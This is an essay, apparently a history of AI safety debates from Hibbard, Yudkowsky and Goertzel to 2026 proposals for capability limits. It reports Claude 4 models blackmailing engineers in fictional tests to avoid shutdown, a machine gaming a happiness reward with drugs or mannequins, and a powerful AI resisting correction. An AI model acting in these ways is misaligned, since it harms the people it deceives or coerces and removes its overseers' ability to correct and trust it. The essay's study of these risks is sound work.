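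In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) doubted that the extrapolated wishes would agree. Any forecast of humanity's development covers many possible futures, and people might want different things in each. If the AI then declined to act, nothing would stop another group from building a superintelligence by a different method. This is a serious practical objection, because a machine that fails safely gives no protection against a rival's unsafe one. Hibbard also argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem was an obstacle to the Singularity Institute's plan to prove that an AI's goals would never change. This objection is weaker, because the theorem shows that some true statements cannot be proved within a given system, not that this statement is one of them.

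### The dispute over happiness

In 2001 Hibbard suggested a more direct approach, which was to build superintelligent machines to value human happiness. They would recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. The machines would use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to favour the behaviour that brings the most reward. They would also have a model of the world, to work out which of their actions had made people happier years later. Hibbard wanted to add up everyone's happiness, giving extra weight to unhappiness and to the long term.

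Hibbard thought designers should make the machine's reasoning accurate and otherwise leave it alone, because safety should come from its values. These values could start simple. A baby loves its mother for her warmth, milk and smiles, and as it learns about the world, this love grows into a rich attachment to a particular person. He expected a machine's concern for happiness to grow in the same way, and to keep changing as human values changed.

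In May 2003 Yudkowsky replied that such a machine could satisfy its goal with a drug that made everyone happy, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work well as long as it lacked the power to replace people, or expected to lose if it tried.

Suppose that trainers build a program that scores recordings of people for happiness, and use the score as the machine's reward. During training, the highest scores always go to happy people, because the trainers have only recordings of people to show it. Later the machine learns to build very small objects, and finds that a tiny smiling figure scores nine tenths as much as a happy person but takes a millionth of the resources to maintain. With the same resources, it can now get 900,000 times as much reward from figures as from happy people.

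Hibbard replied that this machine would not be intelligent, because an intelligent one would have a model of the world that connected human happiness with family, friends, freedom and worthwhile work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He said the happiness in his wife's voice mattered a great deal to him, but he never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

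This reply assumes that a mind with an accurate picture of the world will also interpret its goal as its makers meant it. Yudkowsky assumed that it would pursue whatever its reward actually measured. The machine in the example can tell that the figures are not people, but this does not affect its reward. Hibbard's wife is a poor comparison because he cares about her and values the sound of her voice partly for that reason.

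Hibbard had a better answer in 2006, after Yudkowsky wrote about a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces. He pointed out that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, and no human mistakes a molecular smiley face for a person. If the recogniser scores the faces zero, the machine has no reason to make them. This refutes the example as Yudkowsky usually told it.

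Accuracy does not solve the problem, because a recogniser that is accurate about the things people normally meet may still be wrong about things nobody has ever made. Suppose it wrongly accepts one in a billion of the objects a machine could build. A machine that considers a trillion designs will find about a thousand of these errors, and it will favour the ones that are easiest to build. Accuracy also does not rule out the drug, because the people who take it are real and really are happy. Hibbard's machine would associate existing drugs with misery, but a drug with no bad effects would pass every test. The objection to such a drug is that many people would not want to live that way, which is a fact about their wishes rather than their happiness.

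By then Hibbard had also replaced the fixed recogniser with one that kept learning. In his 2004 design, one set of processes learns to recognise people and their happiness, and the people it currently recognises confirm or correct its judgements. Another set learns how to act, with those people's happiness as the reward. The corrections would catch many errors, provided that real people were still able to object. If the machine ever counted the mannequins as people, their supposed judgements could outweigh those of real people.

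Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any goal that refers to something in the world. He also thought Yudkowsky was inconsistent, because Yudkowsky's own system would change its rules if people screamed, and so would have to recognise a scream. Hibbard was largely right. Yudkowsky's proposed goal, coherent extrapolated volition, also requires a machine to identify people and work out what is in their minds, which is harder than judging a smile. Yudkowsky gave good reasons to think that happiness was the wrong goal, but he didn't show that his own would be easier to give a machine.

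### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel expected an AI to learn values much as a child does, by living and working with people. When he blogged in 2010 about his own project, OpenCog, supporters of the Singularity Institute told him they hoped it would fail, so that it would not kill everybody. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, replied that he had never seen a clear argument for this fear. He therefore reconstructed one himself, with four premises:

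1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values would probably soon lose its respect for them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. If the AI was not provably friendly beforehand, a hard takeoff would very probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist.

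Goertzel thought the first premise was reasonably plausible. He doubted the second because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a clever human, and he expected progress towards that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong opinion about how such a takeoff would end, and he thought people would learn more by experimenting with early systems.

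Nobody picks a mind at random, so the first premise matters only if developers have little control over which mind they get. Goertzel's answer to the second premise is incomplete, because people with different values still share most of their psychology, and a machine might share none of it. The harder problem is getting anything like human values into the machine at all. Goertzel proposed teaching them, because he thought that people understood their own values mostly through practice and empathy and could not write them down precisely.

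For the same reason, he did not believe that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof needs an exact definition of safety, and it relies on a theory of physics that scientists may later revise. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might provably keep its original goals, but it needed far too much computing power to build. These are good arguments against demanding a proof, but they do not justify going ahead on weak evidence.

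Goertzel proposed building artificial toddlers, video game characters and household robots, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. People could then decide together whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He worried much more about malicious people misusing early AIs than about a hard takeoff.

On the discussion site LessWrong, readers of Goertzel's post argued about whether great intelligence brings empathy with it. One reader thought that a superintelligence would cooperate with people, because destroying them would mean giving up endless gains. Another appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Others answered that the principle does not protect a trading partner whom the stronger party can take apart for materials.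 One remarked that his wholehearted support would be worth less to an unfriendly AI than his spleen. This objection seems right, because trade might give a machine a reason to keep people while it needed them, but after that the reason would have to come from its goals.

Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running the Institute, replied for it in an exchange of letters, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). He agreed that the Institute should have published a careful philosophical argument years earlier. He offered a recent paper, which Goertzel mostly accepted because it claimed only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. Goertzel had never denied that possibility, but he still wanted an argument that disaster was likely.

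Muehlhauser and Goertzel also disagreed about whether a superintelligence could have a stupid goal, such as turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser said that this goal was stupid only by the standards of someone with other goals. A machine with that goal would judge any proposed change to it by how many Mickey Mouses resulted, so it would probably refuse. Goertzel suspected that no real mind could run entirely on explicit goals, because doing so would take too much computing power. Its goals might therefore drift as it dealt with the world, and he felt strongly that they would drift away from anything so pointless, though he admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. Some drift seems quite likely, but it would not necessarily benefit people. A machine could drift from Mickey Mouse to something equally useless to them, or away from a goal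 they had been happy with.

### Why takeoff speed matters

Each of these approaches has a way of correcting a mistaken goal, and each depends on something different:

| Approach | What would correct a mistaken goal | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving morality to the machine | The machine's own reasoning | Moral truths exist, and any sufficiently intelligent mind will act on them |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The machine's forecast of what people would object to | The first version can already identify people and predict their wishes fairly well |
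| Reward for happiness | People's continuing reactions | The machine does not drug, deceive or replace them |
| Teaching and experiment | Researchers who study early systems | Faults appear while the systems are weak, and later systems resemble earlier ones |

The last two need time, and a hard takeoff would leave none, so the machine would have to start with the right goals or a reliable way of finding them. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the machine to correct itself. He did not expect programmers to get the correction procedure exactly right the first time, but it had to work well enough to improve itself in the right direction.

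He also believed that Hibbard could recommend government regulation only because Hibbard imagined a world with no seed AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI. Hibbard denied saying any of this and pointed to his extensive writing about training young AIs. But he did expect the transition to take years or decades, and his method suits a transition that slow much better than a takeoff lasting a weekend.

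A slow takeoff helps only if people can see the machine's mistakes. If a household robot with Hibbard's reward shuts a crying child in another room so that it sees fewer unhappy faces, the parents will notice the same day and the manufacturer can fix the fault. But if a machine treats people well only because it cannot yet build mannequins, twenty years of good behaviour would not reveal the problem. Once it was powerful enough, it might also resist correction. Yudkowsky realised early on that a machine with a fixed goal would not let anyone tamper with it, because that would make the goal harder to achieve.

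### Whether trained values carry over

Developers now train AI systems to behave well and can test how well that training generalizes. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. To address this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models in several ways and compared how often they misbehaved.

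The researchers began with about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, in which the AI always resisted temptation. These reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. These worked about as well with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a separate, broader assessment. In another experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

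This is encouraging for Goertzel's approach, since the researchers learned about a machine's values by studying it, and some of what they taught it carried over to unfamiliar situations. It also weakens an argument Yudkowsky made in 2004, that stating moral principles to an AI would be useless because they make sense only to a listener with human psychology. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and seem to pick up enough of the background for explanations to help.

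Other results are closer to what Yudkowsky feared. After training on scenarios like the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, so its good score made it look safer than it was. Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing examples with a program trained to judge answers, which is loosely similar to Hibbard's recogniser. That worked even worse than their first attempt, and they think the program judged this kind of situation poorly.

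Kutasov and colleagues do not think these methods are enough alone. They do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its other training rewards cheating, and they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover. The methods may also work less well on more capable models. The experiments involved models that people could still stop and retrain, so they provide little evidence about a machine that could prevent this.

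## Choosing which technologies come first

If nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right goals, people could instead influence what else exists by the time somebody builds one. People might be cleverer by then, or have had longer to work on the problem. In 1993 Vinge compared the Singularity to an avalanche. He thought nobody could prevent it, but "we are the initiators", and people could choose how it began. He added that it might not be clear which push was right.

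### Cleverer people

Intelligence amplification means making people more intelligent, by biological means or by close links with computers. Vinge thought it was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in humans. He wanted people to take networks and interfaces more seriously, but he did not want less AI research. His suggestions included letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments and connecting computers to the optic nerve, which he thought might carry about a million bits a second.

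Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would offer some clearly safer approaches. By the end of the essay he was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. An informal reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also worried that people had evolved to see competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced human. The machine would be kinder only if its designers managed to make it so, whereas an enhanced person starts with ordinary human attachments.

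*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel 2011) reports a different objection from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, a critic of gradual merging. He argues that the human part of any hybrid would rapidly become irrelevant, because a grain of sand could in principle out-compute the whole human race. Chess, Vinge's own example, has followed this pattern. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Programs are now so strong that a human partner seems to add almost nothing.

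### Uploads

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed that designing a mind is one of the hardest tasks engineers will ever attempt, which was his impression after nine years of AI research. Computers might then match the brain's power long before anyone could program them to think. But someone could still copy a brain, using a good model of how each small part, such as a cell, responds to its neighbours, and a scan recording the state and connections of every part. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works.

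Most of the consequences Hanson foresaw came from copying uploads. Suppose an uploaded contract lawyer would rather exist on low pay than not exist, and a lender will pay for the hardware. She can keep making copies of herself, which need no childhood or law school, until lawyers' wages fall close to the least she would accept. Lenders would look for capable people who could tolerate hard lives, so copies of a few such people might soon make up most of the population. Hanson expected total wealth to rise, and thought ordinary people with shares or land could grow richer even as their wages fell.

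Hanson argued against delaying uploading because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. If the hardware for one upload costs $1 million when scanning could first be ready, and the price halves every two years, a billion dollars buys hardware for 1,000 uploads at first and 32,000 after a ten-year delay. Copies of the first few people could then fill far more jobs before anyone else is copied. In a footnote, Hanson predicted the opposite for nanotechnology, because ordinary manufacturing would improve during the delay and make the eventual jump smaller.

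This is a fairly good argument that a late transition would be more sudden and unequal, but it doesn't show that the transition is worth hurrying towards. In Hanson's own account, competition reshapes uploads until they value whatever earns the best long-term return. People who fear that AI will pursue something other than human values have reason to fear this too.

### Whether uploads would make AI safer

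Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute asked whether uploads would be a good stepping stone to AI. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants expected uploads to make the arrival of AI safer.

She gave several reasons in a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. People know a lot about human motives, so they could design institutions for uploads in advance. Uploads could also stretch a short lead into a long one. If a project four years ahead of its rivals could run uploads at a thousand times human speed, the uploads would have four thousand subjective years to think about safety. Uploads would also speed up along with their computers, so the computers would not seem to them to get faster. That would favour understanding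 an AI design over adding more computing power.

Salamon did not expect a world of uploads to be stable. Uploads could do AI research faster than people, so they would probably lead to AI, and a group of copies of one upload might seize power along the way. She was least certain that anyone could make uploads come first. Uploading requires powerful computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of these also helps engineers build an AI that borrows ideas from the brain without copying a particular person's brain.

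A 2011 workshop decided against speeding up research on uploads. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion of the workshop's report, quotes the deciding reason, that such work would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner. The participants were not optimistic about the alternative either, and put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI came before uploads.

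The commenters disagreed about how much the uploads' extra time would help. One argued that researchers racing to build AI would get the same extra time as those trying to make it safe, so the odds would hardly change. Another replied that whoever led in uploads would have no strong reason to build AI immediately and could stop to think. Both could be right, depending on how widely uploads spread. A 93-day lead, equal to the gap between the best open and closed AI models in late 2026, would give the leader about 250 years at a thousandfold speed-up. That time would help only if the leader alone had uploads and chose to spend it on safety.

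Interest in the idea has continued. Sandberg co-chaired the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* in Oxford. In the comments on a later post, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, its author still counts on uploads having plenty of time to work out their values once the most dangerous period is over. But AI is now far ahead. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Uploads could probably come first only if AI developers stopped for a long time.

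### Relinquishment

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought people should leave some technologies undeveloped. In his 2000 Wired essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", he named genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics as the main dangers because their products might copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and government laboratories, but these technologies might let people cause mass destruction with little more than knowledge, and companies were developing them for profit.

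Joy considered building defences instead. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous ones. Joy thought it might attack the biosphere itself. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant limiting dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His best precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons. These weapons took enormous effort to create, but others could then have copied them easily, so the United States was safer without them. The precedent is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban and secretly broke it.

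Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these technologies were inevitable and urged ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he called giving up technological progress "economic suicide". In CIO's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he described a race to develop defences and argued that broad relinquishment would only distract people from it. But he accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, in which developers give up particular dangerous designs and continue with the rest of the field.

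More, who also answered Joy in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), mentioned Drexler's idea of nanomachines that quickly stop working without an ingredient rare in nature. But More expected careless or hostile developers to ignore even such limits, so he wanted open societies to move faster. He also found relinquishment unethical because it would deny treatment to billions of sick people. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction of humanity" that people had learned to excuse.

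Kurzweil's position depends on defenders keeping up with attackers, which Joy had given reasons to doubt. Joy's position depends on nearly everyone agreeing to stop, which More thought had practically no chance of happening. Muehlhauser and Goertzel also thought people were unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily.

### Whether a ban is impossible

In 2003 Hibbard argued that prohibiting AI was politically unlikely and technically impossible. AI would keep creating wealth and freeing people from work, so politicians would struggle to choose a point at which to stop it. As the technology matured, outlaws would find it easier to build their own machines, and only a worldwide halt to technological progress could prevent this. Vinge had similarly argued that any advance in automation gives its owner such a competitive advantage that forbidding it merely ensures that someone else gets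 it first.

Hibbard weakened his own technical argument later in the same post. He favoured regulation, and he answered the objection that secret projects would overtake law-abiding ones by saying that having to hide large computers and skilled staff would slow them down. It would also slow them down under a ban. Developers now train the leading systems in enormous data centres, so a ban would probably be easier to check than he expected, at least until better algorithms made smaller computers sufficient. His political argument has held up better, since the governments and companies that would have to agree to a ban are among those that gain most from AI.

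Even if someone is bound to build a superintelligence eventually, a ban might still be useful because it could delay this. A ban that collapsed after thirty years would have given researchers thirty more years to work on the machine's goals.

### Arguments for haste

Other writers thought that waiting was dangerous. Moravec favored haste because of the threat from asteroids and deadly viruses. In a passage from *Mind Children* quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he reasoned that larger disasters happen less often, so a culture that grew fast enough could keep ahead of them and have "a finite chance of surviving forever".

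Natural disasters that could wipe us out are too rare to justify much hurry. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping it out each century, the odds of lasting that long would be less than one in a trillion. The risk is therefore probably much lower, and waiting fifty years to build the machines more carefully would add very little danger from nature. Moravec also wanted culture to survive, and his robots could carry it on without any people.

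In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled a debate in the late 1990s about whether nanotechnology would favour attackers. Some people had proposed impregnable walls of diamond, and he pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon. He came to believe that a war fought with nanotechnology could end intelligent life on Earth, and he wanted a superintelligence to exist before such a war. At the time he also expected a superintelligence to work out morality for itself, so he saw little harm in hurrying. Once he gave up that belief, hurrying meant less time to solve a problem that might kill everyone.

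In 2003, Hibbard answered a related argument that regulating AI would leave the world exposed to an attack with self-copying nanomachines. He thought unregulated AI was almost certain to be unsafe, and that this outweighed any small increase in the risk of an attack. His conclusion follows from his estimates, but he had no data for either.

More's point about ageing reappears in Bostrom's recent work. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, if everyone who might ever live counts equally. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asked what would be best for people already alive. They have about forty years left on average, but might live for 1,400 if a superintelligence cured ageing. With these figures, building one raises their life expectancy unless it has more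 than about a 97% chance of killing them all.

That calculation compares building a superintelligence with never having one, rather than with waiting ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so after a ten-year delay a superintelligence would come too late for roughly 7% of those alive today. Even if we ignore future generations, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by seven percentage points. In many of Bostrom's models, the best plan is to move quickly until a superintelligence is within reach, then pause briefly before putting it fully to use.

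### AI before nanotechnology, or after it

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) proposed a general policy of differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, especially those that guard against the dangers of other technologies. For example, a vaccine factory is far more useful if it opens a year before an engineered virus escapes than a year after. Supporters of the policy need only believe that people can change which technologies arrive first, not that anyone can stop progress.

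AI and nanotechnology are harder to put in order, because each changes the risks of the other:

| Order | Risks it reduces | Risks it adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | A superintelligence with good goals could design defences against nanotechnological weapons | People have less time to prepare for AI, and a superintelligence with bad goals could soon develop nanotechnology for itself |
| Nanotechnology first | People have more time to work on the machine's goals | People face nanotechnological war without a superintelligence's help, and much cheaper computing makes AI easier to build without understanding it |

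Bostrom suggested in 1998 that, given enough computing power, methods such as neural networks might produce superintelligence within a few years. In a 2003 paper on the ethics of AI, he leaned towards developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. He argued that a superintelligence could help people survive nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive its dangers and then those of superintelligence.

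Suppose nanotechnology has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if people face it without superintelligence, and superintelligence has a 30% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 70%. But if hurrying superintelligence raises its risk above 44%, it is safer for nanotechnology to come first. The choice therefore depends on how much safer superintelligence would become with more preparation, as well as on how dangerous nanotechnology is.

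The choice of which technology to develop first also depends on forecasts of when each will arrive. In 2000, Joy thought that machines able to build almost anything molecule by molecule were quite likely within twenty years, but they did not arrive in that time. Anyone who had rushed to develop AI before then would have given up time to prepare for it in order to avoid a war that was not yet possible.

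Bostrom's policy is also hard to apply because it can be difficult to tell which research is protective. In the LessWrong discussion, two commenters who accepted the policy disagreed about whether to work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. One had mostly stopped working on it because it seemed to help dangerous AI as much as Friendly AI, and thought only ethics and the methods of philosophy were clearly safe subjects. The other replied that decision theory helps explain what it means for a machine to have preferences at all, so giving it up would mean giving up on Friendly AI.

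### Goertzel's AI nanny

Goertzel thought that none of these plans would work. He expected China and Russia to take advantage if the United States gave up AI and nanotechnology. He doubted that slow-moving regulators could enforce even fine-grained relinquishment, and he thought Yudkowsky's plan needed astounding breakthroughs. He hates bosses, so it was with some reluctance that he proposed in 2011 building an "AI nanny" to protect people while they worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted.

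The nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include helping to end disease and scarcity, and stopping any technology that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly becoming more intelligent, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance. It would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he called somewhat arbitrary. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that prevents the Singularity forever.

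The main objection, given in the wiki article *Nanny AI*, comes from Muehlhauser and Salamon, who argued that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a Friendly AI. Goertzel had already rejected a stronger claim, that a nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI, as wholly implausible. He thought the hardest part of Friendly AI was keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically redesigned itself, and a nanny would not redesign itself in this way.

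This reply removes one serious problem, but the nanny's designers would still have to give it the right goals to begin with. To judge what most people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand, the nanny would need something like the predictions in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Goertzel included a goal of being open-minded about whether it had misunderstood its instructions, but he admitted that it might misunderstand that goal too. A mistake would be very hard to correct, because the nanny would be a singleton with the power to stop anyone from building a rival.

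The plan also fits badly with Goertzel's own suspicion, in his 2012 letters to Muehlhauser, that a real mind's goals might drift. If they do, a list of goals is a poor guarantee of how an AI nanny would behave over 200 years.

### Limits on capability in 2026

The current dispute is mainly about how far AI should advance before safeguards catch up. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI laboratories to agree to limit how far AI exceeds human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

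This is a form of differential technological development, with safeguards as the protective technology. It also gives people some of the time that Goertzel wanted from his proposed AI nanny, without putting a machine in charge. But the laboratories would need to agree on a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

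Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A model trained this way can become much better at programming or research without getting better at predicting text, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while its models grew more powerful. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to cheat if cheating earns a reward, so a badly chosen limit could encourage a kind of progress that may be harder to make safe than the kind it slows.

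## Research institutes and open projects

Someone has to choose a machine's goals or decide which research is protective. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes Good's 1970 proposal that people start an association to consider the ultraintelligent machine. He hoped they would have thoroughly discussed the machine's implications and the safeguards by 1980, but he did not suggest that the association build anything.

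Later writers disagreed about the role of institutions. Bostrom founded an institute to study the risks of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky helped found one to build it. Goertzel and Hibbard thought that any developer should work in public.

### An institute inside a university

Nobody seems to have started Good's association by 1980. The closest thing to it was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, mainly with a donation from the entrepreneur James Martin. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, the goal was to anticipate technologies that could fundamentally change human existence. AI was only one of these. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a mission to study humanity's "big-picture questions", including its worst dangers.

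Unlike a mailing list, a university could offer salaries, academic publishers, and a name that officials and reporters would take seriously. Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute from 2011, saw it and Oxford as complementary. Oxford would bring credibility and peer-reviewed papers, while the institute was free to do work that a university would find too strange. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, written at Oxford, is probably the best example of what supporters hoped for.

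The institute also depended on the university, and this eventually ended it. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute reported that the Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020, and had decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who had worked there for many years, blamed bureaucratic obstacles. He calls his final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an epitaph and warns that it is not unbiased.

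The closing statement adds that AI laboratories, government agencies and many research centres now study topics that once barely survived on the margins of one philosophy department. By Good's standard that is a success, although it came decades after his deadline. But an academic institute can only offer arguments, and this one could not make anyone who was building AI act on them.

### Yudkowsky's plan to build one

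In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained how to create a seed AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005. He announced the plan on the Extropians list on the first day of 2000. The year 2010 was his estimate of the deadline for getting there before a war fought with nanotechnology, not the date he thought most likely.

He thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget, so he wanted a whole industry to do most of the work, largely for its own reasons:

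1. Volunteers would write a programming language called Flare and a general framework for AI programs called Aicore. Both would be open source, so anyone could read, use and change the code for free.
2. Businesses would adopt Aicore because it made ordinary software cheaper to write. It would specialise first in computer code, helping programmers to find bugs and maintain large systems.
3. Companies would add modules for their own fields, such as cash-flow analysis, and people would feed many of the improvements back into the shared framework.
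4. When the framework was good enough, a paid team would use it to create a seed AI and run it on a rented supercomputer.

Yudkowsky hoped to have a substantial number of users after about four years, leaving six years for everything else. A new non-profit institute would pay for the first prototype and the final project. He guessed that registering it would cost between $1,000 and $12,000, and that the last stage would need $100 million or more. He rejected venture capital because an investor would probably insist on a secret design. A secret project would have ten full-time developers, whereas an open one might have one full-time developer and a thousand volunteers.

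He was right that AI would be useful for programming and that businesses would pay for it. But the systems they paid for came from private companies training neural networks, not from volunteers writing modules by hand.

Openness in this plan was meant to speed up development and had little to do with safety. Yudkowsky still expected a superintelligence to work out morality for itself, so he had little reason to keep a working design away from careless people. He worried more about interference from his own supporters. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is almost ready to run when the institute's board loses its nerve or insists on unworkable rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

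He asked who should decide how to program the final AI and answered, "Well, me, of course." More generally, he thought the decision should go to whoever knew most about the machine. He did not think even a vote of the whole planet would help, because he regarded the deepest decisions as engineering questions. To protect the engineers, he wanted their contracts to let them leave together and take the code to a new institute. He also wanted to publish the accounts and everyone's salary, partly to make it easier to start again elsewhere. If governments restricted the work, the project could move to Australia or China.

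These rules would have protected the engineers from a nervous board but left everyone else exposed to the engineers' mistakes. Yudkowsky argued that a person who understood the AI well was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal". Yet the plan rested on his early view of machine morality, which he soon gave up. If his team had succeeded on schedule, intervention by the board might have prevented a disaster.

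### From building to recruiting

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. By September he had marked much of the plan as obsolete. He explained in a note at the top that a private team would now design the seed AI in three stages, that the Institute did not intend to use open-source methods, and that an AI industry might not be necessary.

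He gave a technical reason for the change, which was that a better understanding of seed AI had led him to think building one might take fewer resources than he had expected. If it turned out to be harder, he could still fall back on the old plan. He first gave up openness because he thought he could manage without the extra help. The danger of sharing a design became a reason for secrecy only later.

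The private team never built a seed AI. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that work on Flare began in July 2001 and that the Institute cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003, Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that he needed "extremely bright programmers" and hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality. Over the next few years, the Institute came to work mostly on recruiting and fundraising. It moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations that winter, and in May 2006 the Institute held its first Singularity Summit, at Stanford.

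Yudkowsky wrote much of his planned book as blog posts, and in 2009 he used them to start LessWrong. In 2010 he began publishing a Harry Potter story about rationality, through which several of the Institute's larger donors first heard of it. Timelines also lists the purpose that the Institute gave on its tax returns, which became less focused on building a machine:

| Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
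| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe self-modifying AI, support new research and foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory and details of safe self-improving AI, support research, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
| From 2013 | Do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", build a superintelligence with humane goals |

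The three strategies in the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) were to solve open problems in the theory of Friendly AI, to recruit more people and raise more money, and to run the organisation better. The plan has no schedule for building an AI, and Yudkowsky's original deadline for creating a superintelligence had passed the year before. By 2011 the Summit attracted about a thousand people each year, and LessWrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month. If annual donations rose by $500,000, the Institute would hire two more full-time researchers and run a two-week summer programme for exceptional young mathematicians and programmers.

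Yudkowsky had come to believe that nobody knew how to give a machine good goals. If so, more programmers would only have brought the danger closer, so his retreat from building AI makes sense. But it meant that his Institute, much like Bostrom's, could only publish ideas and hope that builders used them, and it lacked Oxford's prestige.

### Karnofsky's criticism

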